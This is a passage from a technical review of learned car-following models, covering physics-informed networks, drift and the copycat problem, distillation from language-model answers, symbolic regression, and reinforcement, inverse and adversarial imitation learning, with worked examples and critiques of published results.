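Too much training makes a network fit the noise in its examples. Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, set aside a quarter of their data for validation and another quarter for the final test. They stop training when the validation error no longer improves, in one run after 53 passes through the training data. They also shuffle the individual time steps before splitting the data. States a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so shuffling can put near copies of training examples in the test set. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, avoid this by splitting the data by vehicle, so that no driver appears in both sets.

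### From the present state to the recent past

The early designs were feedforward networks whose only input was the present state. *TransFollower* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2022) cites one from 2003 with two hidden layers, which used the driver's desired speed as well as the usual three inputs. Mo and colleagues start their history with a 2007 network that predicted drivers' behavior more accurately than the Gipps model did. In their reinforcement learning study, Zhu and colleagues trained a feedforward network with the same layers as their policy to isolate the effect of the training method.

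Drivers take time to react, and a modeller can include this delay by pairing each state in the table with a later acceleration. At ten samples a second, a one-second delay pairs the state in row 1 with the acceleration in row 11. Mo and colleagues use this delay when they fit formulas to NGSIM. To reproduce the driver's behaviour in a replay, the controller must then also use the state from one second earlier. If it gets the current state instead, it brakes a second sooner than the driver did, which is less human-like but safer.

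The recordings do not give a clear value for the delay. The best-fitting delay was about 0.4 s when Abassi and colleagues predicted acceleration 0.8 s ahead, and 0.7 to 0.9 s when they removed that 0.8 s shift. They conclude that the shorter figure comes from how they set up the data and does not measure reaction time.

Recurrent networks take in a sequence of states and carry a summary of it forward. This helps because two drivers in the same state are likely to act differently in the next second if they reached it differently. For example, one may have just finished braking while the other is about to catch up with the leader. The usual recurrent network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which units called gates multiply parts of the stored summary by numbers between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep) at each time step. *Platoon trajectories generation* (2019) reports that an LSTM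 reproduced drivers' asymmetric behaviour, such as different responses when speeding up and slowing down, better than the IDM. It also describes the gated recurrent unit, a simplified LSTM that other researchers had applied to car following.

A longer history is not always better. When Mo and colleagues tested different history lengths using 20 training examples, only a 1 s history gave better results than the present state alone. The LSTM did worse with 3 s of history, probably because it had more to learn from the same few examples.

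A transformer takes in the whole sequence at once and calculates how much weight to give each moment in each prediction. TransFollower reads 4 s of speeds and gaps, and then the leader's speed over the next 11 s. It outputs all 110 of the follower's speeds together instead of building one prediction on another. On 16,890 test events from Shanghai, its error (the mean squared errors of gap and speed added together) was 8.07, compared with 22.5 for the IDM, 31.8 for an LSTM and 50.6 for a plain network.

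This is a large improvement in reconstructing a recorded drive, but a car cannot use the model as a controller because the model needs the leader's motion over the next 11 s, which is not available while driving. The plain network was also a weak baseline. Judging by its published layer sizes, it processed each moment separately, and the gap was not among its inputs. The IDM's better result than the LSTM is more informative, because the LSTM had the same information as the transformer.

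### Adding a formula to the loss

A large network can fit a small data set in many ways, most of them wrong for states outside it. The one that Mo and colleagues used on NGSIM has five middle layers and about 330,000 weights. They restrict it with a formula such as the IDM. The program picks extra states for which nobody recorded an acceleration, calculates the formula's answer there, and penalises the network for departing from it:

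loss = α × (mean squared difference from the drivers, over recorded states) + (1 − α) × (mean squared difference from the formula, over extra states)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the formula has no influence. Suppose α is 0.7. In a recorded state the driver brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the network at 0.8, a squared difference of 0.09. In an extra state the IDM brakes at 2 m/s² and the network at 1, a squared difference of 1. The loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.363, so training mostly corrects the network towards the formula. The engineer can fit the formula's parameters beforehand or let the program adjust them along with the network's weights. Adjusting them together gave lower errors with the IDM.

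These physics-informed networks beat both the plain network and the formula on NGSIM, mainly when data were scarce. Mo and colleagues trained them on only 5 to 100 recorded states, at most ten seconds of driving, and the advantage shrank as the number of states grew. In a separate test on artificial data, the IDM term reduced the error by 16.8% in "emergency braking" and by 1.3% at constant speed. The emergency braking was mild, never exceeding 2 m/s², well below the hardest braking in the Shanghai recordings.

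The IDM also reproduces the drivers' gaps when fitted to their driving. Fitted to 100 NGSIM states, it had a desired time gap of 0.5 s. At a steady 10 m/s, it settles about 7 m behind the leader, a time gap of 0.7 s, which is shorter than the one-second reaction time the researchers assume for the same drivers.

Penalizing a network during training for departing from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can reduce collisions without eliminating them. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained plain and physics-informed networks on the same recordings and counted collisions in replays. The physics-informed networks had 28 to 40% fewer collisions than the plain ones, depending on the recordings, while the IDM by itself had none.

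### How small errors build up

A bias of 0.1 m/s² is hard to notice in a one-step test because it adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. In a replay, if nothing corrects it, the speed error after t seconds is 0.1 × t and the position error is 0.05 × t², so the follower is about 11 m out of place after 15 s. If the bias is towards the leader, the 15.9 m gap of an average "aggressive" Shanghai driver shrinks to less than 5 m in that time, and the car is still closing at 1.5 m/s.

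Errors that vary at random shift the follower's position much less. If the error is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1 m/s² at each tenth of a second, the one-step score is the same, but the follower is typically only about 1 m out of position after 15 s.

A controller that responds to the gap also limits the gap error caused by a constant bias in its output. If the linear ACC formula has a gain of 0.1 on the gap and 0.1 m/s² is added to every output, the car settles only 1 m too close, because each metre of missing gap produces 0.1 m/s² of braking. A drift of 11 m therefore requires a weak or missing response to the gap. The training loss doesn't directly measure that response, and a network can predict most recorded accelerations well without it.

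Drift also takes the follower into states that are missing from the training data. The network trains on states that drivers reached but acts in states that its own earlier outputs produced, a problem Rahmani and colleagues call covariate shift. Suppose it starts braking half a second late. It ends up closer to the leader than the recorded drivers came at that speed, and the training data don't show how to recover because those drivers braked in time. The network must extrapolate, and if it again brakes too weakly, the next state is even further from the training data.

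In a simulated line of cars, each follower also reacts to the errors of the car ahead. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated such lines behind recorded leaders. The errors of traditional car-following models were on average 126.7% higher when the leader's speed oscillated strongly than when it oscillated mildly.

Newer and much larger driving models have the same problem. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests of UniAD and VAD, two well-known networks that plan a car's path from camera images. In staged encounters with stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicles, UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%.

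### Repeating the last action

Giving a network access to past motion creates another fault. A driver's acceleration changes little in a tenth of a second, so repeating the last action is an excellent prediction of the next. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) describes how a car-following network that receives the driver's previous actions as inputs is likely to repeat them when it drives.

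Suppose a driver holds a steady speed for 10 s, then brakes, increasing the deceleration evenly to 3 m/s² over 2 s and holding it there for 3 s. A rule that repeats the previous recorded acceleration is right except during the 2 s build-up, when it is off by 0.15 m/s² at each 0.1 s step. Its mean squared error over the 15 s is 0.003, less than a third of the error from a steady 0.1 m/s² bias. In a replay, however, the rule repeats its own previous output, which starts at zero, so the car never brakes.

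Researchers have often reported this fault, under names including the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) illustrates it with a car at a red light, where a rule that repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one when the light changes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), driving networks given the car's past motion scored better in validation but drove worse than networks without it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the typical symptom as braking late or not at all.

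Removing past accelerations from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a network can infer them from past speeds. Speeds of 25.0 and 24.9 m/s a tenth of a second apart, for example, show that the car was braking at 1 m/s². *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that networks commonly recover past actions from other inputs. A network can also rely too heavily on the present speed. Because a stopped car usually remains stopped for the next tenth of a second, the network can learn never to pull away.

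Smoothing the data can encourage networks to copy the previous acceleration, because it makes neighbouring accelerations more strongly correlated. Abassi and colleagues warn that this inflates the accuracy of sequence models. In their smoothed NGSIM data, prediction errors one time step apart had a correlation of 0.93. When they instead predicted the average acceleration over the next second, the previous acceleration had a weight of just 0.15. A longer time step should also reduce reliance on the previous acceleration. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) gives its networks the shuttle's previous acceleration but trains them with one-second steps. It then tests them by feeding their outputs back as inputs, a kind of test that exposes copying.

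Several fixes target the shortcut itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* trains the network to discard information about the previous action. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an older fix for cars that fail to pull away, which requires the network to predict the car's speed as well. It proposes identifying the true causes of the driver's actions instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the fault has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

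### Training on the states the network reaches

A more general remedy for both drift and copying is to measure the training error on the trajectory that the network's own outputs produce. This is fairly simple in car following because the three-line update is just arithmetic. The program can run a whole replay and trace the error back through every time step to the weights. A bias that adds 0.01 to a one-step loss then adds more than 100 m² to the squared gap error at the 15th second.

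TransFollower is trained on the error in gap and speed over the full 11 s. This partly explains its low test error, but how much is hard to judge because the network is also given the leader's future motion. The recorded leader and follower fix the target in whole-trajectory training, so the network learns only to return to one driver's path from the errors it makes during training, which still includes few emergencies.

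Better evidence comes from models that predict paths in general traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a model on a mix of recorded states and states the model had produced. Compared with training on recordings alone, this reduced collision rates by up to 27.0% on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, and by up to 79.5% at dense intersections. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), models trained with and without their own states began each simulation with equal collision rates, but the benefit of including those states grew as the simulation went on.

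The other approach is to collect corrective examples. In dataset aggregation (DAgger), the network drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the program adds these examples to the training data and retrains the network. An expert is hard to find for human-like car following, because nobody can ask a driver from the 2012–2015 Shanghai recordings what they would have done 4 m closer to the leader. A formula can supply the labels, but the network then copies the formula rather than a human driver in the states where safety matters most. Rahmani and colleagues list easier methods that disturb the driver's controls during recording or alter the recorded path afterwards, so that the data include recoveries.

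So far, corrective training has improved steering more than braking. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrained part of openpilot, a driver-assistance system in production use, on drives that deviated from the route and returned to it. Route following improved, but the number of test scenes in which the car was at fault for hitting something in front of it stayed at 15, because the corrections covered only the sideways path. Braking still depended on the original model's estimate of the car ahead and on a separate rule.

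### Copying a language model's answers

If recordings lack the dangerous states, an engineer can generate those states and use a large language model instead of a driver to choose the accelerations. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 combinations of speed, gap and relative speed, described each in words to DeepSeek V2.5, and prompted it five times per state for a realistic, safe, human-like acceleration. They kept the most common answer. In one example, the model miscalculated the time to collision and gave −5 m/s², but its other four answers were 1 m/s², so they kept 1 m/s².

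A small network then learned to reproduce the answers, a process called distillation. It runs fast enough for a car, and engineers can calculate how its output changes with each input. The team used this to add two penalties:

loss = mean squared difference from the answers + 5,000 × monotonicity penalty + 0.9 × string-stability penalty

The monotonicity penalty applies when a longer gap leads to less acceleration, or when closing faster leads to more. String stability means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along a line of cars. Let A, B and C be the changes in acceleration per unit of speed, gap and relative speed. With relative speed as the leader's minus the follower's, a small disturbance shrinks if

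A² − 2B − 2AC > 0

For the ACC formula with gains of 0.1 on the gap and 0.5 on relative speed, B is 0.1, C is 0.5 and A is −0.1 times the time gap. At a time gap of 1.5 s, the expression is 0.0225 − 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.0275, so the disturbance grows. At 2 s, it is 0.04 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.04, so the disturbance shrinks. The penalty pushes the expression's lowest value over all steady states above zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the network in replays from highD and two NGSIM motorways, Interstate 80 and US 101. The distilled network had no collisions and an average gap error of 5.6 m. The table gives the gap error and total collisions for the other models, each trained on one data set and tested on all three.

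| Model | Trained on Interstate 80 | Trained on US 101 | Trained on highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 6.2 m, 0 collisions | 13.6 m, 0 collisions | 11.9 m, 0 collisions |
| Plain network | 7.7 m, 149 collisions | 8.1 m, 127 collisions | 11.4 m, 249 collisions |
| Physics-informed network | 9.3 m, 108 collisions | 7.4 m, 76 collisions | 8.5 m, 162 collisions |

The distilled network's error was 10% lower than the best IDM's. On Interstate 80, the IDM fitted to that road's data still matched drivers more closely than the network did, with an error of 4.8 m against 5.4 m.

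The absence of collisions is more likely due to the invented states than to the stability penalties. The invented states include short gaps at high speed, which recordings rarely contain, and a version trained on the raw answers without penalties had no collisions either. However, relative speed in the training set never exceeds 5 m/s in either direction, so the set has no examples of situations like approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s.

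Stability also trades off against similarity to human drivers. The gap error was lowest with a string-stability weight of 0.6, but the network was unstable at that weight. At 0.9, it was stable but slightly less like the recorded drivers, which fits the observation that human traffic often amplifies disturbances.

### Recovering a readable formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of adjusting the weights of a network. The program combines basic quantities through simple operations, fits each candidate to the data and keeps the one that predicts best. Abassi and colleagues tried more than 10,000 candidates on 4.77 million NGSIM rows from 3,060 drivers. The best short formula was

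acceleration = −0.468 + 1.266 × tanh(Δv) + 0.194 × s / v

The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so drivers' response to relative speed appears to level off too. The last term is proportional to the time gap. At 25 m/s, with a 30 m gap and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the formula gives −0.468 − 1.220 + 0.233 = −1.46 m/s². When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the formula gives zero acceleration at a time gap of 0.468 / 0.194 = 2.4 s.

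The team's eight runs used different smoothing, prediction targets and groups of drivers. The tanh term came first in all of them, while the other term changed. The formula explains 29% of the variation in acceleration about 0.8 s ahead. A fitted IDM did worse than always predicting the average acceleration.

A reader can check such a formula for danger by inspection, which is impossible with 330,000 weights. The braking this formula gives can never exceed 0.468 + 1.266 = 1.73 m/s². A car travelling at 25 m/s, 100 m from a stationary queue, needs to brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop in time, but the formula gives about 1 m/s².

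Abassi and colleagues counted crashes in 30-second replays with 100 vehicles kept out of the training data. They also tested a longer formula with terms for speed range, driver style and time to collision, and it predicted acceleration slightly better.

| Controller | Crash rate | Speed error at 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 3.5% | 5.45 m/s |
| Longer formula | 44.5% | 8.92 m/s |
| Longer formula with emergency rule | 2.5% | 5.30 m/s |
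| IDM | 0.01% | 9.15 m/s |
| Constant speed | 34.4% | 12.57 m/s |

The emergency rule makes the car brake at 2 m/s² or more when the time to collision falls below 1.5 s. Without this rule, a car controlled by the more accurate formula crashed more often than one that held its speed and ignored the car ahead.

The added term for time to collision (TTC) is a more likely cause of the crashes than the training target, which Abassi and colleagues blame. The target was the driver's acceleration 0.8 s in the future rather than the braking needed now, but they fitted the short formula to the same target, and it rarely crashed. The TTC term equals 3.197 − 3.223 × tanh(TTC), which is almost zero at long times to collision but adds 0.7 m/s² of acceleration at 1 s and 1.7 m/s² at 0.5 s. It slightly improves the average prediction but cancels most of the braking just before impact.

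## Reinforcement learning that aims to reproduce a driver

Supervised copying scores a network on states that the driver reached. Reinforcement learning can instead let the policy drive through whole replays and reward it for staying close to the recording, so the policy trains on the states that its own errors produce. Some researchers write the reward by hand, while others infer it from the recordings or train a second network to supply it.

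### The DDPG algorithm

DDPG trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic takes in a state and an acceleration and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the car applies that acceleration now and follows the actor afterwards. Once training is over, the car needs only the actor to drive.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues designed the algorithm for actions that vary continuously in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The earlier deep Q-network has a critic but no actor, so it must compare every action to find the one with the highest estimated value. For a robot arm with seven joints, even three settings per joint give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. This argument for the algorithm is weaker in car following, where the controller chooses only an acceleration. Steps of 0.1 m/s² between −3 and 3 m/s² would give only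 61 choices.

At each time step of a simulated drive, the program does the following:

1. It takes the actor's acceleration for the current state and adds random noise.
2. It moves the car with the three-line update and calculates the reward.
3. It stores the state, acceleration, reward and next state as one row in a table called the replay buffer, and drops the oldest row when the table is full.
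4. It draws a random batch of rows and adjusts the critic.
5. It uses the critic to adjust the actor.
6. It moves slow copies of both networks, called target networks, slightly towards the current ones.

For each row in the batch, the critic's target is

target = reward + γ × (target critic's estimate for the next state and the target actor's acceleration there)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the estimate for the next state is 18. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2. If the critic's present estimate is 17, training raises it a little towards 18.2.

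The actor has no correct acceleration to copy, so the program calculates how the critic's estimate changes with the acceleration. If the estimate falls by 0.8 for each extra m/s², the program adjusts the actor's weights so that the actor outputs a lower acceleration in that state.

Successive moments of a drive are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order overfits to the latest few seconds. To avoid this, training draws random batches from a replay buffer, so each batch mixes moments from different parts of the drive. In the car-following study by Zhu and colleagues, the buffer holds 10,000 rows, or about 17 minutes of driving, and each batch has 256 rows.

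The target networks are slowly updated copies of the actor and critic that guard against a feedback loop. The critic is trained towards a target that includes an estimate of future reward. If the critic supplied that estimate itself, an error could raise the target, which would raise the critic's next estimate, and so on. Using the copies to compute the target delays this. At the rate Zhu and colleagues use, each update moves a copy 1% of the way to the current network, so 100 updates after a one-off change, the copy has closed 63% of the gap. When Lillicrap and colleagues left out the target networks, learning was very poor on many of their tasks.

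The noise makes the car try accelerations that the actor would not choose. Independent noise at each step would mostly cancel out, and the car would barely leave its usual path, so DDPG normally uses noise that carries over from step to step. In the car-following study, each noise value keeps about 85% of the previous one, so a push towards the leader lasts for several steps.

DDPG training can still fail. In a car-racing game, some of Lillicrap and colleagues' runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, while others with the same settings produced no sensible policy. The result of a DDPG study therefore depends partly on which trained policy the researchers keep.

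### A reward for matching the recording

In 2018, Zhu and colleagues described their controller as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to model car following. They trained one policy per driver, with 70 stretches for training and 30 for testing. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 30 units, because deeper ones brought no benefit. The reward they evidently intended is

reward = −log( |simulated speed − recorded speed| / recorded speed )

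and they also tried a version with gaps in place of speeds.

The published formulas have no minus sign. With a recorded speed of 10 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s gives a logarithm of −4.6 and an error of 1 m/s gives −2.3, so the larger error earns the larger reward. A policy trained that way could not have matched the drivers, so the program presumably included the minus sign. Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhu's, print it in their modified 2023 version.

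Even with the right sign, the logarithm is an odd choice. Reducing an error from 1% to 0.1% adds the same 2.3 to the reward as reducing it from 10% to 1%, although the second change corrects a much larger error. The formula is also undefined when the recorded car is standing still, which is 1.4% of the time, and when the two speeds match exactly, as they do at the start of every replay. The program has to treat those moments separately.

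Neither version penalises a collision. If the recorded gap is 2 m, a simulated gap of 5 m and a simulated gap of −1 m, where the cars overlap by a metre, both have a relative error of 1.5 and earn the same reward. The speed version leaves out the gap. If the policy has drifted 4 m closer to the leader than the driver was, it earns the most by matching the recorded speed from then on, which keeps it 4 m too close.

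The speed reward nevertheless produced more accurate gaps than the gap reward, probably because speed responds sooner to acceleration. After one step, an extra 1 m/s² changes the speed by 0.1 m/s, which is 1% of the Shanghai average of 10 m/s, but changes the gap by only 5 mm. Because future rewards are discounted, an action gets little credit for effects that appear late.

The most accurate policy used the speed reward and what Zhu and colleagues call a reaction delay of 1 s. They implemented the delay by giving the networks the last second of states instead of only the present one, and they enlarged the hidden layers to 100 units. The added history is closer to a short memory than a delay, since nothing makes the policy respond late.

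### Accuracy on the same driver and on others

The table gives the average error (RMSPE) of each model, first on the driver whose data it learned from and then on the other 19.

| Model | Gap, same driver | Gap, other drivers | Speed, same driver | Speed, other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, speed reward, 1 s of history | 18.2% | 21.9% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| DDPG, speed reward | 18.7% | 28.7% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
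| DDPG, gap reward | 22.5% | 31.1% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| IDM | 21.9% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Recurrent network | 23.8% | 24.3% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Local regression (Loess) | 30.7% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Plain network, supervised | 36.2% | 44.3% | 14.2% | 14.5% |

The abstract rounds the best policy's errors down to 18% for gap and 5% for speed.

The networks in the second and last rows differ only in how they were trained. Training by reward in replays instead of on single accelerations cut the gap error from 36.2% to 18.7%. This is good evidence that learning from the states the policy itself reaches helps, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is needed. The recurrent network, which was trained on the gap error of whole replays without a reward or critic, reached 23.8%. A fairer comparison would have been a plain network trained the same way, but the study didn't include one.

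Zhu and colleagues chose the final policy in a way that understates its error on the same driver. They ran 60 passes through the training stretches for each driver and kept the version with the smallest sum of training and test errors, so the 30 test stretches helped choose the policy they were meant to test. If the last 40 versions were equally good and chance moved their training and test errors independently by about one percentage point, picking the smallest sum would lower the reported test error by about 1.5 points. The size of the effect is unknown, but it could easily exceed the 0.4-point difference between the first two rows. It is less likely to explain the 3.7-point lead over the IDM.

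The errors on other drivers are a cleaner test, because those drivers' recordings weren't used to choose the best policy. On those drivers, its error is 5.5 points lower than the IDM's and 2.4 points lower than the recurrent network's. Without the one second of history, however, the speed-reward policy did worse on other drivers than both the IDM and the recurrent network, although removing the history made little difference on the same driver. Zhu and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their view that the lead comes from reinforcement learning, which they say generalises better because it learns how to make decisions instead of fitting data.

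Adding the history made results worse with the gap reward and with the supervised network, and Zhu and colleagues left those two variants out of the comparison.

They also tested whether a policy could adapt to a new owner. They took three drivers' policies, emptied the replay buffer and retrained each policy on another driver's recordings. The error stayed flat at first, because learning starts only once the buffer has enough rows. It then rose sharply as the noise pushed the car into unfamiliar states, and settled below its original level after about eight passes, or roughly four hours of simulated driving. A car could retrain in the background while still driving with the old policy. An engineer should check the new policy before switching, because the temporary rise in error means that a policy adopted too early could be worse than the one it replaces.

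### Inferring the reward from driving

A hand-written reward for matching a recording contains no explanation of why the driver drove that way. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for one. The program starts from recorded driving and looks for a reward that would make this driving a good choice. An engineer first picks features, which are quantities a driver might care about, such as the time gap, the closing speed or the square of the acceleration. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

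reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The program's task is to find the weights. One difficulty is that drivers are inconsistent, so no set of weights makes everything they did optimal. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating driving as partly random. In their model, the probability of a trajectory (the whole course of a drive) is

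P(trajectory) = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Σ exp(total reward), summed over all possible trajectories

In a maximum entropy model, each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, but trajectories with lower reward still occur. The model is called "maximum entropy" because, among all models that reproduce the driver's average features, it requires the fewest other assumptions.

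To fit the weights, the program subtracts the model's predicted average for each feature from the recorded average, and shifts that feature's weight in the direction of the difference. Suppose a driver can follow at a time gap of 1, 2 or 3 s, the time gap is the only feature, and the recorded average is 1.5 s. With a weight of 0, all three gaps are equally likely and the model predicts an average of 2 s. The difference is −0.5, so with a step size of 0.5 the weight becomes −0.25, and the prediction falls to about 1.84 s. After more steps the weight settles at −0.83. The model then gives the three gaps probabilities of 62%, 27% and 12%, and predicts the recorded average of 1.5 s.

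This small reward correctly describes the driver's choices but would be disastrous as a controller's objective. Because the weight is negative, a gap of 0.5 s scores better than 1 s, and touching the leader scores best. The recordings contained no such choice, so the fit had no evidence against it. A feature that peaks at some preferred gap would avoid the problem, but the caution would then come from the engineer rather than the recordings.

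Several reward functions can also explain the same driving. A person who follows closely may like short gaps or may want to stop others from cutting in, and controllers built on these two explanations would behave differently when the next lane is empty.

The weighted sum also limits which preferences the reward can represent. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces it with a neural network, which can represent more complex ones. The computation remains heavy because the method must recalculate how a driver would behave each time the reward changes.

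### Personalised adaptive cruise control

*Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit adaptive cruise control to a car's owner. The system records how a person drives and infers a reward for every combination of speed and gap. It then builds a table of the gap with the highest reward at each speed, and an ordinary feedback controller keeps the car at that gap.

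The table also changes while ACC is on. If the driver presses the accelerator, the system infers that they want a shorter gap, and if they brake, that they want a longer one. It estimates the gap the driver was aiming for, changes the entry for the car's speed at the time and smooths the neighbouring entries. It then resets any entry outside a fixed range of time gaps to the nearest limit. After the trip, recordings of these takeovers are used to refine the reward.

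Five people with 2 to 10 years of driving experience tested the system in a simulator, following lead vehicles that travelled at 5 to 30 m/s. Each drove manually to supply the data, then used ACC in 300-second runs, one with a lead-vehicle speed profile they had encountered before and one with a new profile. The researchers measured how often the drivers pressed a pedal and for what share of the time.

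| Controller | Share of time on a pedal | Pedal presses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Preset time gap | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Preset time gap, adjusted from takeovers | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Inferred reward | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Inferred reward, adjusted from takeovers | 7.5% | 4.1 |

The full system cut both pedal time and the number of pedal presses by about 62%. Most of the drop in pedal time came from the simple adjustment, which doesn't require a reward. The inferred table alone gave mixed results, and in three of the ten runs the driver spent more time on the pedals than with the preset gap. Combined with the adjustment, the table did reduce the number of presses. However, one of the five drivers pressed a pedal 29 times a minute in one run with the preset gap, and excluding that driver lowers the cut in presses from about 62% to 56%.

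The preset controller was also easy to beat. It offered time gaps of 1, 3 and 4 s, and the two longer gaps exceed any setting in the ISO standard for ACC. None of the three would have suited a driver who likes 1.8 s, which is close to the average in Shanghai.

The number of takeovers is a reasonable measure of driver satisfaction. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) found that more frequent takeovers among people using driver assistance were associated with lower satisfaction, especially in conditions the system was built to handle. It also found large differences between drivers. But takeovers don't measure safety. A driver who prefers to tailgate will stop pressing the accelerator once the car tailgates, which improves the score. Zhao and colleagues' system prevents this with a lower limit on the time gap, which they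 set from drivers' reaction times and manufacturers' experience rather than through learning.

Researchers can also use an inferred reward to study drivers. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,024 highD events in which the car behind followed at 1 s or less with 465 in which it stayed at least 3 s back. Drivers with a tailgater kept closer to the car ahead but otherwise drove more cautiously. A policy that receives only speed, relative speed and gap cannot distinguish the two situations, so it would reproduce some of the tailgaters' effect even when the road behind is empty.

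### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs neither a formula for the reward nor a list of features. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy from the driver. The discriminator receives a state and an acceleration and outputs the probability D that they came from the policy. The policy's reward is

reward = −log D

If the discriminator puts the probability that an action came from the policy at 90%, the reward is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.3. The program alternates between training the two networks. As the policy becomes more like the driver, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, which the policy is then trained to remove. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance.

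In *Modeling Car-Following Behaviors and Driving Styles with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2020) applied this to 42 men who each drove an instrumented car for 90 to 110 minutes on roads around Huzhou and Xi'an. The recordings yielded nearly 1,000 stretches of car following. They again used k-means to sort the drivers, this time into 26 aggressive and 16 conservative, and trained one policy per group on the last second of states.

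They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of DDPG. A PPO policy assigns probabilities to possible accelerations and draws one at random. Training raises the probability of accelerations that turned out better than expected, but gives no further credit once an acceleration's probability has changed by 20% in one round. This limit keeps a lucky result from changing the policy too much.

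On stretches held out of training, the policy's average error was 19.4% for gap and 5.6% for speed, lower than for the IDM or a recurrent network. The policy also came closest to the drivers' distributions of time headway. These percentages are almost the same as those from Shanghai, but the gaps were about twice as long, so the gap error was larger in metres. At the aggressive group's average gap of 34 m, a 19.4% error is 6.6 m, while Shanghai's 18.2% error is 3.2 m at the average gap there. The held-out stretches also seem to include drivers from the training data, which makes the test easier than one on unseen drivers.

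In three sample replays, the recurrent network followed the recording as well as the adversarial policy did for about 10 s and then drifted away from it, as models trained by supervised imitation tend to. *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* reports that Kuefler and colleagues had earlier found a similar advantage for GAIL in highway driving, mainly in predictions more than 3 s ahead.

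The design of the reward suggests a more modest conclusion than Zhou and colleagues' claim that the learned strategy extends to states outside the data. In a state that no driver ever reached, the discriminator can distinguish the policy from a driver whatever the acceleration, so every action receives almost no reward. This discourages the policy from entering such states, but once it is in one, the immediate reward gives it little help in choosing how hard to brake. Training also included no separate penalty for crashes, although the study used one when fitting the IDM.

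### Newer policy-optimisation methods

In *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior* (2025), Liu and He used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first used on language models, to train a policy that imitates human drivers. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts from comparable situations. If four accelerations score 2, 3, 5 and 2, the average is 3, so training makes the third more likely and the first and last less likely. GRPO limits each round's change to the policy in the same way as PPO.

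The reward is again the logarithm of the relative speed error, now with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. The printed formula still lacks the minus sign before the logarithm, so it rewards large speed errors as long as the policy doesn't cause a crash.

Liu and He tested the method on 999 stretches from NGSIM and 354 that they recorded from trucks on the 830 km route between Wuxi and Qingdao. They compared it with GAIL, the IDM, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for varied actions. The errors are mean squared errors.

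| Method | Gap error, NGSIM | Gap error, trucks | Speed error, NGSIM | Speed error, trucks | Jerk, NGSIM | Jerk, trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.7 | 33.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| GAIL | 26.6 | 64.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 50.9 |
| IDM | 30.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| PPO | 30.9 | 43.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 20.7 |
| SAC | 36.4 | 42.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 21.6 |

GRPO reproduced the gaps best on both datasets, narrowly on NGSIM and clearly on the truck data, but the IDM matched the truck drivers' speeds better.

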